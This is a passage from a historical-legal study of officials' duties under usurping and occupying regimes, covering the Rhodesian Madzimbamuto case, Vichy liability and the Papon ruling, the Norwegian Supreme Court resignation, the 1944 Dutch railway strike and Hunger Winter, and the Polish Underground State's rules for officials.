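European courts reached similar results. *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, by Hahlo, cites Dutch supreme court decisions from 1840 and 1847 on Limburg, a province that had broken away in the 1830s. Under these decisions, the usurpers' measures of internal government stayed in force for the public benefit, except where the lawful government had dealt with them specially after its return. *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles* (Massot, 2013) traces the French doctrine of the "de facto official" to an 1883 ruling on marriages in Montrouge, near Paris, performed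 by a councillor who lacked proper authority. In 1944 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, used related reasoning for emergency measures taken during the exodus of 1940, when people without legal powers had stepped in for the missing authorities.

### The instruction to Rhodesian officials

Most of these judges were looking back on a regime that had already gone. In Rhodesia, the lawful government had to instruct officials on the very day of the usurpation. When Ian Smith's cabinet declared independence on 11 November 1965, Britain dismissed the ministers, and the Governor, who represented the Queen, issued a public statement. The report of the later case in the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from British colonies, gives the text. Citizens were to avoid anything that would "further the objectives of the illegal authorities". Within that limit, they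 had a duty to maintain law and order and to "carry on with their normal tasks". This applied equally to judges, the armed services, the police and the public service.

Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the House of Commons much the same that day, saying that public servants should do no work for the regime that "would tend to further the success of the rebellion" (Hansard, 1965). On 14 November the Governor repeated his instruction and refused Smith's request that he resign. Rhodesian officials could therefore hear their instructions at once, unlike most Dutch officials in 1940.

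In the instruction, the Governor assumed that officials would stay, and he ruled out one class of acts, however useful. He did not ask officials to weigh the population's gain against the usurper's, which the Dutch benefit test required.

A treasury official might pay pensions and also have orders from the regime to arrange secret tobacco exports, after Britain has banned purchases of Rhodesian tobacco. Under the benefit test, the value of the pensions could outweigh the harm of the exports. The official would then stay, and the test would not require him to refuse either task. Under the Governor's instruction, he would pay the pensions but refuse to arrange the exports.

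Many tasks were less clear. Wilson announced that Britain would not recognise passports that the regime issued or renewed. Issuing passports was a normal task, and a family might need them to visit a sick relative, but each new passport also presented Rhodesia as an independent state. The instruction did not make clear whether a passport clerk should keep issuing them.

More seriously, the instruction prohibited helping the rebellion but did not mention harming the population. Rhodesia had detained people without trial under emergency laws before the declaration of independence, so a policeman could regard such detentions as part of his normal work. The Dutch Commentary of 1943 was better on this point because it named the persecution of the Jews and told officials to take no part in it.

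Britain also made no arrangements to pay officials, so those who obeyed the Governor drew their salaries from the government he had told them not to help.

### Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke

Five days before Smith declared independence, Desmond Lardner-Burke, the justice minister, ordered the detention of Daniel Madzimbamuto, whom the Rhodesian authorities had repeatedly detained or restricted since 1959. He gave the order under a lawful state of emergency, which could last only three months unless the Legislative Assembly agreed to extend it. Britain had suspended the Assembly, so the emergency ran out on 4 February 1966. The regime then extended it under its own new constitution and kept Madzimbamuto in prison, so his wife went to court.

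In September 1966 two judges appointed under the old 1961 constitution found the regime unlawful but upheld the detention, because they thought the country needed some effective source of law to avoid chaos.

The appeal court went further in January 1968, when Chief Justice Hugh Beadle held that a government in effective control could do whatever its lawful predecessor could have done. Two of his four colleagues already considered Smith's government lawful for internal purposes. Only Judge Fieldsend maintained that a court created by the 1961 constitution could not recognise any government formed outside it, though he would uphold particular acts out of necessity.

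Madzimbamuto's wife won on a technical point, because Lardner-Burke had relied on an invalid regulation. He immediately issued a new order under a different regulation, and Madzimbamuto stayed in prison.

In July 1968 the Privy Council ruled in her favour by four votes to one. Lord Reid, writing for the majority, accepted that a usurper can eventually become the lawful ruler. This had happened in Pakistan in 1958 and Uganda in 1966, where the new government no longer had a rival. But Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia. If Smith's government were already lawful, Britain would be opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own rights.

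Reid said there might be a general principle that upheld a usurper's necessary acts, but it could not override Parliament. An Order in Council, a form of government legislation, had transferred the power to make laws for Rhodesia to London on 18 November 1965. Any new law made in Rhodesia was therefore void, however badly the country needed it. The Governor's instruction could not change this, and officials could follow it only as far as the Order allowed. Reid did not think the American cases helped either. The judges in them had ruled on private claims after the war, and Congress had not passed a comparable law.

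According to Reid, the law from before the declaration still applied, so there was no legal vacuum. A registrar could presumably go on marrying people under the old marriage law. But a country also needs new budgets and by-laws. By 1968 London had made 38 Orders in Council that affected Rhodesia, but none used its power to make ordinary laws for the colony. Reid acknowledged that the judges were in an extremely difficult position, but he declined to consider how loyal citizens could now carry on with their normal tasks.

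**Lord Pearce's dissent.** Pearce agreed that the regime was unlawful, but argued that judges could uphold one of its acts if it met three conditions, which he took from Fieldsend:

- The ordinary running of the country reasonably required it.
- It did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution.
- It did not directly help the usurpation, was not meant to, and did not run against the lawful ruler's policy.

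Pearce inferred Britain's policy from its conduct. Britain had told officials to carry on and had never withdrawn the instruction. It had left the regime to pay them, and in 1967 it had appointed one of the sitting judges as acting chief justice. Pearce reasoned that the civil service would break down within weeks at most if officials ignored every order from an unlawful minister, so the instruction must have allowed them "a reasonable margin of tolerance". He conceded that paying taxes or doing any job helps a government in some sense, but he did not think the instruction concerned that kind of help.

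The two sides also read the Order in Council differently. Reid considered it drastic and unqualified, while Pearce thought it was only meant to stop the regime from misusing the 1961 constitution. On 24 November, the government described the Order to the Commons as making "the minimum temporary amendments" that the regime's actions called for (Hansard, 1965). This fits Pearce's view better, though the same speaker also said that the Order would keep the necessary constitutional powers in British hands.

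Pearce's approach is more convincing for routine administration, where the majority's approach gave officials very little help, than for Madzimbamuto's detention. Pearce held that the detention did not impair Madzimbamuto's rights, because a lawful government could have detained him in the same way and probably would have. But the lawful constitution required the Assembly to approve a longer emergency, and that safeguard was missing. Sydney Kentridge, who represented Madzimbamuto's wife, pointed out that no American case had upheld detention without trial. Locking up opponents is one of the more direct ways to help a usurpation, and Pearce admitted that the case might be close to the limit.

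**The response in Rhodesia.** Rhodesian judges refused to follow the Privy Council's ruling. Lawyers defending 32 men accused of bringing weapons into the country relied on it at trial. NZPA-Reuter's *Court "Not Bound" By Privy Council* reports that the trial judge rejected their argument on 9 August and added that the regime was now lawful internally. The men were sentenced to death. The appeal court dismissed their appeals in September, according to The Press' *Rhodesian High Court's Ruling On Constitution* (1968). It now held that Smith's constitution was the only valid one. Fieldsend resigned on grounds of conscience.

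Within two years, the Rhodesian courts moved from upholding an unlawful government's necessary acts to declaring that government lawful. The appeal judges said that resigning might cause chaos and hardship for people of all races. They also thought the Privy Council had made it impossible to stay on under the old constitution, so they could continue only by accepting the new one. The strictness of the Privy Council's majority may therefore have pushed them towards Smith's government. Officials then had opposite answers from the Privy Council and the Rhodesian appeal court about what the law was. A law-following AI, a proposed kind of AI agent that obeys its principal but refuses to break a core set of laws, would face the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide whose laws count.

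### Vichy and the ordinance of 1944

Marshal Pétain's Vichy regime had a better claim to be lawful than Smith's. On 10 July 1940 a large majority of the French parliament gave his government the power to draw up a new constitution, so officials could reasonably conclude that they owed it obedience.

There were two main objections to the legality of Pétain's regime. Parliament arguably had no right to hand over the power to make a constitution. It had also required the nation to ratify the new constitution, which it never did, and Pétain took over the power to make laws almost at once. These objections were strong, but a junior official in Bordeaux could hardly have been expected to settle them in the summer of 1940. The orders the regime then gave its officials were much easier to judge.

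Vichy governed each department of France through a prefecture, the office of the state's local representative, the prefect. From October 1940 prefects could intern foreign Jews. The Conseil d'État's *Case Papon* (2002) describes the prefecture's role in the Gironde, the department around Bordeaux. Its Service for Jewish Questions kept an up-to-date register of Jews. French police helped to arrest people on the register and intern them, often in a camp at Mérignac, and French officials helped to organise convoys to Drancy, a transit camp near Paris. The Germans then deported them to Auschwitz. Lenica reports in *La responsabilité de l'État du fait de la déportation de personnes victimes* (2009) that 76,000 people, including 11,000 children, were deported from France because they were Jewish, and that fewer than 3,000 returned.

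In an ordinance of 9 August 1944, General de Gaulle's provisional government declared that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist. This made Vichy only a de facto authority, whose acts were void in principle. But the ordinance expressly annulled only certain acts, including all those that discriminated against Jews, and left the others provisionally in force. Much of Vichy's legislation survived this way.

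The result was close to that of *Texas v. White*, because France kept the rules of ordinary life and rejected those incompatible with the Republic. But the French government chose which rules to keep instead of leaving the choice to judges. Officials could therefore see more clearly which rules still applied, although a government in exile could not easily have kept a list of valid rules up to date while the usurper was still issuing decrees.

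### Why the French state did not pay

The ordinance helped victims of the anti-Jewish laws recover their posts, but it made compensation harder to get. Lochak (2012), in *Le droit, la mémoire, l'histoire*, describes the case of Ganascia, a judge in Algeria who lost his post under those laws and later claimed damages. In June 1946 the Conseil d'État ruled that he was entitled only to his unpaid salary, unless a special law provided for more. The judges saw no act for which the Republic had to answer, because the law behind his dismissal had retroactively ceased to exist and had come from a body that was not the Republic. In 1952, as Lenica explains, the Conseil d'État treated such losses like war damage, which the state compensated only if parliament decided that it should.

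This reasoning confused validity with responsibility. If a dismissal was void, the judge should get his post back, but someone still dismissed him. The International Court of Justice kept the two separate in 1971, when it held that South Africa's acts in Namibia were invalid and that South Africa was still accountable for them.

The French position also had a political purpose. De Gaulle's supporters had fought Vichy in the name of the Republic, and accepting Vichy's debts would have seemed to concede that Vichy had been France. As late as September 1994, President François Mitterrand said on television that the Republic had nothing to do with Vichy's crimes and that he would not apologise in France's name.

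By then the position was difficult to defend, because historians, notably the American Robert Paxton, had shown since the 1970s that Vichy began persecuting Jews on its own initiative. On 16 July 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, spoke on the anniversary of a mass round-up of Jews in Paris in 1942. He said that 450 French policemen and gendarmes had carried out the Nazis' demands, and that France had "committed the irreparable" that day. The speech had no legal force, but Lochak found that the legal advisers who recommended rulings to the Conseil d'État referred to it repeatedly in the following years.

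### The Papon case

Maurice Papon was secretary-general of the Gironde prefecture from June 1942 to August 1944. On 2 April 1998 a criminal court in Bordeaux sentenced him to ten years in prison for complicity in crimes against humanity. He had helped arrest and intern 76 Jews who later died at Auschwitz. The next day the court ordered him to pay the victims' families and other civil parties 4.72 million francs, or 719,559 euros, in damages and costs.

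Papon then asked the state to pay this sum for him. A 1983 law requires the French state to cover damages that a court orders an official to pay, unless the official committed a "personal fault" that can be separated from the job. In its ruling of 12 April 2002, the Conseil d'État held that the state pays everything if only the administration was at fault, and the official pays everything if only the official was. If both faults contributed, judges divide the cost according to how serious each was.

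**Personal fault.** Papon argued that he had obeyed his superiors and acted under German coercion. The judges gave three reasons for rejecting this:

- He had agreed to take direct charge of the Service for Jewish Questions, although this was not part of a secretary-general's job.
- He had gone beyond his instructions, on his own initiative, to make the searches, arrests and internments as fast and efficient as possible.
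- He had tried to make four of the convoys as large as he could. In particular, he had made sure that they included children who had been living with foster families since the deportation of their parents.

German pressure alone could not explain this. The judges called his behaviour inexcusable because the acts and their consequences were exceptionally grave. It was a personal fault even though he had committed it in the course of his work.

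All three reasons concern things Papon did beyond what his post or orders required. Jacob Lentz had likewise done more than he had to at the Dutch population registers. The ruling is less clear on whether an official who did only what he was ordered to do would be personally at fault. The judges' emphasis on the gravity of the acts suggests that he could be, but they did not have to decide this.

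**Fault of the service.** The judges then looked at what the French administration had done independently of Papon. It had created the Mérignac camp, given prefects the power to intern foreign Jews, set up the Service for Jewish Questions and its register, and ordered police and officials to help with the arrests and convoys. These acts did not result directly from German coercion, and they "permitted and facilitated" the operations that led to deportation. Much of this system was already in place when Papon joined the prefecture in June 1942.

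The interior minister still maintained that the state was not liable. Sophie Boissard, who advised the judges on the case, replied that the Republic had kept Vichy's administrative structures, most of its officials and many of its laws, and so could not refuse its liabilities. The judges also used the ordinance of 1944 against the minister. They reasoned that by declaring the discriminatory acts void because they were plainly illegal, the ordinance had implied that carrying them out could be a fault.

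The judges ordered the state to pay half of the 719,559 euros, which left about 360,000 euros for Papon. They published no calculation and said only that this was a fair estimate in the circumstances. The division concerned money and did not reduce his criminal guilt. It is uncomfortable that a case brought by one of the perpetrators first established the French state's liability for the deportations, and that it halved what he had to pay. But if the judges had blamed Papon alone, they would have implied that the register, the camp and the orders to the police were nobody's fault.

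According to the International Crimes Database's *Papon v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights found in July 2002 that France had unfairly denied Papon the chance to challenge his conviction. A French court released him that September because of his health. France's highest criminal court confirmed the sentence in 2004, and he died in 2007.

### Liability without further payment

Two months after the Papon ruling, a Paris court stated the general principle more openly. It held that the state continues through changes of regime, so the Republic had to take on everything its predecessors had left. Victims' families then began to sue the state directly.

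In one of these cases, the Lipietz family also sued the national railway, the SNCF, which had carried three family members towards Drancy in a cattle wagon in May 1944. The journey took thirty hours, and they received water only once. In 2006 a court in Toulouse found both the state and the railway liable. On appeal, the administrative courts decided they had no jurisdiction over the SNCF, because it ran a commercial service and had not exercised public powers. Claims against a company that carried out the state's orders therefore had to go to different courts from claims against the state.

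By 2009 more than 400 similar cases were waiting. One came from Madeleine Hoffman-Glemane, whose father, Joseph Kaplon, was a leather worker from Poland. French police had arrested him on a Paris street on 14 May 1941, when she was seven, and in March 1942 he was deported to Auschwitz on the first convoy from France. She asked for 200,000 euros for his suffering and 80,000 for her own. The Paris court that received her claim asked the Conseil d'État for guidance.

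Lenica, who advised the Conseil d'État on its answer, argued that the state had knowingly turned a public service against part of the population, which went beyond failing to supervise its officials. The Conseil d'État's opinion of 16 February 2009, summarised in its *Réparation par l'Etat des préjudices résultant de la Shoah* (2009), extended the Papon ruling to the whole of France. It held the state liable for every act that had permitted or facilitated the deportation of Jews, unless the act resulted directly from German coercion.

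But the judges also held that the state had already done what it could to repair the harm. It had paid pensions, allowances and compensation, and had formally recognised its role, which the judges took to include Chirac's 1995 speech. The opinion confirmed that the state was responsible for what had happened to Kaplon, but it blocked his daughter's claim for damages along with the hundreds of others.

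## Collective resignation and strike in Norway and the Netherlands

The convoys for which the French state became liable could leave only because policemen, prefecture staff and railwaymen came to work. A single resignation would hardly have delayed a train, but a collective withdrawal, in which members of a service resign or strike together, might have.

An occupier can replace a handful of judges much more easily than thousands of signalmen and engine drivers. But if it needs trains only for its own troops, it can bring in just enough staff to run those and leave the population without trains.

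### The Norwegian Supreme Court in December 1940

Norway's Supreme Court opposed the Germans only later in the occupation. After the invasion of April 1940, the King and cabinet left Oslo and eventually went into exile in England. The court was the only lawful state body left in the capital. According to the Norwegian government's *Administrative Council in Oslo 1940*, the court appointed a council on 15 April, with German agreement, to administer the occupied areas. The chief justice, Paal Berg, also played a central part in talks that summer about a government the Germans would accept. In his chapter on Norway in Venema's book, Hans Petter Graver notes that the Norwegian negotiators at one point seemed willing to have parliament dismiss the exiled cabinet.

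The talks failed, partly because the King refused any settlement. In September the German Reich Commissioner, Josef Terboven, banned every party except Nasjonal Samling, Vidkun Quisling's Norwegian Nazi party, and appointed mostly its members to run the ministries.

The new justice minister, Sverre Riisnæs, set out to control who sat in the courts. On 14 November he gave himself the power to extend the terms of individual lay judges and appoint new ones. On 6 December he lowered the retirement age for officials from 70 to 65, but could exempt anyone he wanted to keep. Eight of the eighteen Supreme Court judges were over 65.

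The judges protested that an occupier had no power under international law to make such changes, and that their court had the authority to review them. Terboven replied that Norwegian courts could not review the occupation authorities' laws. On 12 December all eighteen judges resigned, writing that they could not accept his view "without acting in contradiction with our duties". This narrow legal reason probably made it easier for all of them to sign, whatever they had thought of the talks that summer.

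Riisnæs dismissed the eight older judges and called in the other ten one at a time, hoping to keep them, but none agreed to stay. The regime punished no one for resigning, although only the older judges received a pension.

More than eighteen other lawyers refused to join the new court, but Riisnæs needed only a few. Eight judges started work on 4 January 1941. Fifteen served on it during the occupation, and all but one belonged to the party or soon joined it.

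Most of the new judges' work was ordinary. The court received 348 new cases in 1939, 276 in 1941 and 324 in 1943. The bar association at first encouraged a boycott, but within a few months lawyers were appearing as usual. The judges generally followed the old court's precedents. They even upheld mild sentences for Jewish shopkeepers who had sold clothes to German soldiers without ration coupons.

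On some political questions, however, they gave the regime what it wanted. In 1941, after Riisnæs asked them for a general ruling, they held that courts could not review the occupier's judgement of what public order required. They raised the penalty for evading labour conscription from a fine to thirty days in prison. In January 1942 they advised that they saw no decisive constitutional objection to Quisling forming a national government.

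The court was easy to replace partly because only its own judges left. Berg had told all other judges to stay at their posts, and the lower courts, with few exceptions, kept working without questioning the new regime. If the whole judiciary had resigned, that would have been much harder to deal with.

Graver suspects that if the old judges had stayed, they would have had to give way on judicial review and would then have worked much like their successors. The Dutch supreme court stayed, and it gave way on judicial review in January 1942. His argument is less convincing for the opinion on Quisling's government, because the Norwegian judges had publicly said in June 1940 that no new government could lawfully replace the King's. Their resignation did not stop the court's work, but it damaged the court's authority, because Quisling had to get his opinion from judges whom much of the country regarded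 as traitors.

### Trains for the occupier

The Dutch railway company, Nederlandse Spoorwegen (NS), had about 30,000 staff, and the state owned nearly all its shares. Under the directives of 1937, railway workers were to stay at work for the time being but not to carry troops or war material for an occupier. According to Barnouw, Mulder and Veenendaal in *De Nederlandse Spoorwegen in oorlogstijd 1939-1945*, the management soon agreed with the Germans that NS would keep control of its own affairs and run trains for the Dutch population, but would also carry out German orders.

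These orders came to include deportations. NS carried Jews to Westerbork, a transit camp in the north-east, and from there to the German border. It also carried Roma and Sinti, forced labourers and political prisoners. According to a 2019 New York Times article relayed by Tifereth Israel Greenport, about 107,000 Jews were deported, of whom 5,100 survived.

Many people made several of these journeys. Savenije and Vastenhout (2022), in *Beladen transport*, a preliminary study for NS, trace those of Eugen Heilmann, from The Hague, who entered Westerbork in August 1942. He arrived at another camp, Vught, in February 1943, was back in Westerbork in March 1944 and returned to Vught a week later. The Germans deported him to Auschwitz that June. Savenije and Vastenhout found hardly any letters about how the company organised such transports, and strikingly little about them in its annual reports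 and board minutes. This makes it difficult to establish who at NS decided what, or whether anyone objected.

In 1943 people in the Netherlands asked the government in exile in London about a railway strike, partly because of the transports of Jews. The government never encouraged one, according to Fock (1955), the former head of its intelligence bureau, who thought the government was right. When strikes spread through the country in April and May 1943, the management of the Dutch railways (NS) also considered it too early to join. Striking was dangerous, and Anne Frank House's *April May strikes* records that the Germans executed 80 people and shot dead another 95.

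But a strike was also dangerous in September 1944, when the Dutch government in London accepted the risk for the sake of a military operation. The last train of deportees left Westerbork for Bergen-Belsen with 279 people on 13 September, four days before the strike began.

A strike in 1942 might not have stopped the deportations, because Germany could have sent its own crews. But it would have had to take them from other work while it was also fighting in the Soviet Union. After the war, the 1944 strike allowed NS to present itself as part of the resistance. Willem Hupkes, who had run the company during the occupation, objected when the historian A.J.C. Rüter wrote of its "loyal cooperation" with the Germans, and such objections delayed Rüter's book for several years. NS decided only in 2018 to compensate survivors and the widows, widowers and children of victims.

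### The order of 17 September 1944

The strike was meant to help Market Garden, an Allied airborne operation to capture the bridges over the major Dutch rivers as far as Arnhem. The broadcast on the evening of 17 September, reported in a newspaper under the heading *Broadcasts to Holland*, called on all railway workers to strike "in order to impede German transport and troop concentrations". It added that the Dutch government had consulted the Allied high command.

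In Fock's account, the government hardly decided anything. Allied headquarters had included a railway strike in its plans in early September, but for fear of leaks it forbade the Dutch officers who knew to tell their own ministers. On 11 September it had telegrams sent to the railway management, warning of a possible strike. On the day the strike was called, Fock could not reach the prime minister, Gerbrandy, until about noon. Gerbrandy agreed at once but wanted to consult the war minister, Van Lidth de Jeude, who was spending the weekend in Epsom.

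Fock drove there and found the minister hesitant. He doubted that the strike was necessary, and even that the attack on Arnhem was happening. At three o'clock the BBC reported that parachutists were landing there. Fock also made clear that the Allies would announce the strike themselves if the government refused. The minister then dictated a statement saying that the government had ordered the strike after careful deliberation.

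Gerbrandy maintained that he had known about the planned landings since early September and had made the decision himself, with the Queen's approval. But he agreed that only Allied headquarters could choose the moment. The transport minister, Willem Albarda, had no say.

According to the Railway Museum's *Versteeg's Children*, the railway management could tell that the broadcast order was genuine from a coded sentence, which said that Versteeg's children should now go to bed. "Versteeg" was an alias of Hupkes, and the children were his employees. The code could show that the order came from London, but not how the government had decided to give it. The management could not know that the war minister had agreed only that afternoon, or that people in the Netherlands had warned London against a strike.

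Ordinary staff had to rely on the radio. NS was strictly hierarchical, and TracesOfWar's *Hunger winter* explains that some employees kept working at first because their managers had not told them to stop. By the end of the week, all 30,000 were on strike.

### Hiding, pay and German crews

The German official in charge of the railways gave the strikers a week to return. Otherwise, he threatened, the Germans would seize their families, or burn down their houses if the families had gone. At the end of September, the commander of Westerbork sent SS men and Dutch police to railwaymen's homes in the nearby village of Hooghalen. They took everything useful, including livestock, and set the houses on fire.

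Most strikers went into hiding, and the resistance kept paying their wages. Barnouw and colleagues call this an enormous operation that succeeded thanks to the largest bank robbery in Dutch history. Railway workers could therefore obey the government without leaving their families penniless, whereas Rhodesian officials in 1965 depended on the regime for their salaries. Many strikers soon went home because the Germans had found another solution, according to TracesOfWar's *De 30 duizend spoorwegstakers die moesten onderduiken* (2019).

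The Germans responded to the strike by bringing in about 5,000 railway workers from Germany. The strike seriously hindered them in its first week, but after that they could increasingly run their own trains. They had replaced only a sixth of the Dutch staff, but that was enough to move their own troops and supplies. The Dutch population had no train service until the liberation in May 1945.

### The causes of the Hunger Winter

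The Allies withdrew from Arnhem on 25 September, and the north and west of the Netherlands stayed under occupation. The western provinces had 4.3 million inhabitants, 2.6 million of them in large cities, and depended on food from the north-east. After November, official rations in the west fell below 750 calories a day. They dropped to about 500 in January and to less than 370 just before the German surrender.

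This famine, the Hunger Winter, killed about 20,000 people, according to de Zwarte's *The Hunger Winter* (2020). A review of her book in *sehepunkte* (2021) mentions another 15,000 or so related deaths. *The Low Countries* puts deaths from hunger, cold and disease at around 22,000.

| Cause | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Railway strike | 17 September to May | Stopped the trains that had carried about 60 percent of coal and a similar share of potatoes and other perishable food |
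| German ban on food shipments to the west | 27 September to 8 November, with potatoes allowed from 16 October | Blocked transport by water during the potato harvest |
| The front line | From September | Cut off the coal mines of Limburg and three food-producing provinces |
| German seizures and round-ups | From September | Removed ships, fuel and food, and drove bargemen into hiding |
| Frost | 23 December to 30 January | Closed most waterways |
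| Lack of fuel | Worse from October, critical by March | Ended gas and electricity for homes, and food transport by mid-April |

These causes made each other worse. Because of the strike, food for the cities had to travel by road or water. When the canals froze, no Dutch trains were running to carry the food instead, and the Germans had seized many of the tugs that could have kept the channels open. It is therefore impossible to assign each cause a share of the deaths.

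Historians disagree about whether the ban on food shipments, the strike or the frost contributed most to the famine. Many international studies describe the famine as a German punishment, and some wrongly assume that the ban lasted until the end of the war. For about thirty years, Dutch historians have put more weight on the strike and the frost. Some argue that the government in London made the hunger worse by refusing to end a strike that achieved little. De Zwarte rejects explanations that rest on either the ban or the strike alone.

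The Germans lifted the ban before the famine fully developed, which counts against the older view. They did so partly because their army feared unrest and disease behind the front. From December, Seyss-Inquart supported a Dutch shipping company that brought 170,000 tonnes of food to the west in 25 weeks, four-fifths of it potatoes.

The strike was not the only obstacle to rail transport. In September 1944, Dutch food officials argued that Allied bombing had already made normal rail traffic impossible, though they had reason to say this because they were under German pressure to end the strike. The liberated south also went hungry for a time because fighting had damaged its roads and railways, and rations in parts of Brabant fell to 800 calories.

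*Prevenir los disturbios y las enfermedades* (de Zwarte, 2021) cites German documents showing that 1,931 wagons took 28,216 tonnes of potatoes to western Germany between 30 October and 14 December. Almost 50,000 tonnes followed in January and February. Together, these shipments weighed more than half as much as the potatoes that the shipping company brought to the Dutch cities. Some railway lines clearly still worked, so ending the strike could have helped. But the Germans were using those lines to take food out of the country, so nobody could be sure that they would let Dutch crews bring food to the western Netherlands.

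### Who could end the strike

On 22 September, Seyss-Inquart's staff pressed Hirschfeld, the Dutch secretary-general for economic affairs, and Stephanus Louwes, who ran the food supply, to end the strike. They refused, saying that the Allies had called the strike and so should end it, and that officials who tried to end it would immediately lose their legitimacy.

Five days later, a secret message to London reported that Amsterdam had bread for only five days and potatoes for three weeks. Albarda was inclined to end the strike. The war minister replied that this was for Allied headquarters to decide, since it had given the order. Headquarters answered that trains could run again in the west, but not east of a line between Arnhem and Apeldoorn. The ministers then rejected a partial return to work because they feared reprisals against the staff. On 2 October they told the strikers to continue.

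Their fears were reasonable. Seyss-Inquart had promised not to pursue the strikers, but on 1 October the German army rounded up the men of Putten after a resistance attack nearby. It later sent 601 of them to the Neuengamme concentration camp, where all but 49 died. In a speech on 6 October, summarised in Radio Oranje's *Minister-president Gerbrandy over de betekenis van de spoorwegstaking* (1944), Gerbrandy acknowledged that famine threatened the large cities. But he argued that the Germans would use the trains for munitions and plunder, and that the Allies would have to bomb them.

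A government in exile has the legal right to give its officials orders, and governments at war often impose hardships that ministers do not share. The order of 17 September was easier to justify than the decision to continue. Ministers expected the strike to be short, and when Loe de Jong, then a broadcaster in London, raised his doubts, Gerbrandy told him, "Don't worry, Friday we'll be in Amsterdam." By 2 October the ministers knew that the operation had failed and that food was running out. The strikers still had their wages, but the people in the cities who would go hungry had no say in the decision.

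Distance also made it hard for London to judge later proposals. In October, German and Dutch officials agreed to recruit men for the potato harvest, with a promise that they would be exempt from forced labour. After Radio Oranje, the exile government's station, warned that this was a trick, two-thirds of the men who had signed up withdrew and almost nobody else joined. Some resistance groups later admitted that they might have misjudged the plan. London had good reason to distrust the Germans, who rounded up 52,000 men in Rotterdam and Schiedam that November, but its warning also left the cities with less food.

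A time limit would have helped. A two-week strike order would have expired on 1 October unless renewed by ministers, who would have had to justify each extension. The strikers would also have known what to do if they lost contact with London. As it was, Dutch food officials left the decision to the Allies, and Allied headquarters was willing to end part of the strike, but the ministers refused.

Another possibility is to give some authority to people inside the country, who share the consequences. Shortly before the German surrender in May 1945, the Norwegian government in exile authorised the leaders of the Home Front, the main resistance organisation, to govern until its own delegation arrived. Their chairman was Paal Berg, the chief justice who had resigned in 1940.

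## The Polish Underground State as a rival administration

Norway's Home Front received authority to govern only as the occupation was ending. The Polish government in exile gave people inside Poland that kind of authority in 1940, and they built a rival administration, known as the Polish Underground State, which secretly served the lawful state while the Germans ran the visible offices. Some of its members worked only underground, while others kept jobs in German-run town halls, where they had a German superior and a Polish one they could not mention.

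### Why Poland had no secretaries-general

Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in September 1939. Germany annexed the western provinces and ran the centre, including Warsaw and Kraków, as a separate territory called the General Government. It took the Soviet-held east in 1941.

No Polish ministry survived in the General Government. Ługowski explains in *Functioning of the offices of rural municipalities in the Lublin district* that Germans filled the central and district offices and left Poles lesser posts, such as running a municipality. Polish law stayed in force only where it did not interfere with German rule. Even German law gave an official little to appeal to, because the occupiers usually organised their crimes outside the legal process, often without written orders (Salmonowicz, 2017).

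Nobody in Poland could do what the Dutch secretaries-general did in May 1940. A Polish mayor took orders from a German county chief and had no Polish ministry above him that could set conditions. The lesser-evil argument had little force at the top of the state, because Germany offered Poles no posts there that they could have used to restrain it.

In another article, Salmonowicz quotes the historian Werner Rings, who wrote that resistance was a matter of life and death for many Poles but of free choice for most Dutch people. Salmonowicz thinks Rings knew little about Polish resistance, and "free choice" hardly describes the dangerous Dutch strikes of 1943. But the contrast helps explain why the two countries' officials behaved so differently. Senior Dutch officials who went underground had to give up ministries that still had some power, while their Polish counterparts had already lost theirs.

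Poland's lawful government was also easy to identify. It had never surrendered, and it went on working in Paris and then London.

### A state with salaries and couriers

The Government Delegation for Poland was the civilian head of the underground. Its leader, the Delegate, was in effect a deputy prime minister living in hiding. His departments matched the pre-war ministries, and he had representatives in the districts and counties. The main political parties advised him through a committee that later became a small underground parliament. The armed resistance, called the Home Army from 1942, had a separate command. By early 1944 the Delegation had about 15,000 staff.

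*Z frontu walki cywilnej* (Majewski 2012) describes the Directorate of Civil Resistance, a branch led by the lawyer Stefan Korboński that told the population how to behave towards the Germans. In the countryside around Warsaw, it had three to six leading staff in each county. County couriers travelled to Warsaw every two weeks, and county heads once a month. The Germans arrested and killed the entire staff of one county, Grodzisk-Błonie.

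The Delegation paid a section head 800 zlotys a month and a typist 460, with supplements for dependants and for living in hiding. These salaries let some officials leave German-controlled work without losing their income, though the sums were small. Each office submitted a budget every two months, and civil resistance was among the Delegation's worst-funded activities.

Korboński had radio contact with London from August 1941 and could send urgent messages directly to the government. He also supplied news to Świt, a radio station in Bletchley, England, whose broadcasters pretended to be in occupied Poland. The station could report a raid on a cattle train within days, which made the underground seem to be everywhere.

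Schooling was the Delegation's largest service. The Germans had closed Polish secondary schools and universities, leaving only primary and vocational education. In 1943–44 nearly 6,000 teachers secretly taught more than 90,000 secondary pupils in four districts of the General Government, and about 10,000 students took university courses. Many of these teachers also worked in permitted schools. The underground gave older pupils false employment certificates so the Germans would not seize them for forced labour.

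### Rules for Poles in German-run offices

In November 1939 Germany compelled prewar municipal staff to return to work, according to *Grzegorz Rossoliński-Liebe, Polnische Bürgermeister und der Holocaust* (Sitkiewicz, 2025), a review of a book on Polish mayors. That month, a committee of Polish ministers in Paris decided that Poles could take such posts, provided these did not depend on a political undertaking. The ministers were partly accepting what Germany had already imposed, but officials at least learned that their own government did not regard them as traitors for going to work.

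From mid-1941 the underground prepared more detailed rules, with separate instructions for officials, judges, railway workers, doctors and other groups. Around the end of that year it drew up a Code of Civic Morality listing 25 offences, and in 1942 it began using its newspapers to ban particular tasks.

| Work | Rule | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal, railway, postal, forestry and health administration | Allowed if it required no political undertaking | Loss of civil rights and profession for officials who could have helped Poland and did not |
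| Relief and medical care, in cooperation with the Germans | Allowed | None for the work itself |
| Jobs in factories the Germans had taken over | Tolerated, but workers should work slowly and badly | None for the work itself |
| Collecting compulsory food deliveries | "As little, as late, as bad as possible" | Flogging or loss of civil rights for zealous officials |
| Recruiting or selecting workers for Germany | Forbidden | Loss of civil rights |
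| Joining street round-ups | Forbidden | Loss of civil rights |
| Informing on fellow Poles | Forbidden | Death |

Like the Dutch Commentary of 1943, these rules listed forbidden tasks, so officials had much less to weigh than under the benefit test. A clerk was allowed to issue ration cards but not to pick the workers for the next transport.

The code also imposed a duty that the Dutch directives of 1937 lacked. Point 7 made it an offence for anyone in the enemy's service to pass up a chance to help Poland. Officials who stayed at work were therefore supposed not only to avoid harming anyone but also to warn people or lose a file when they had the chance.

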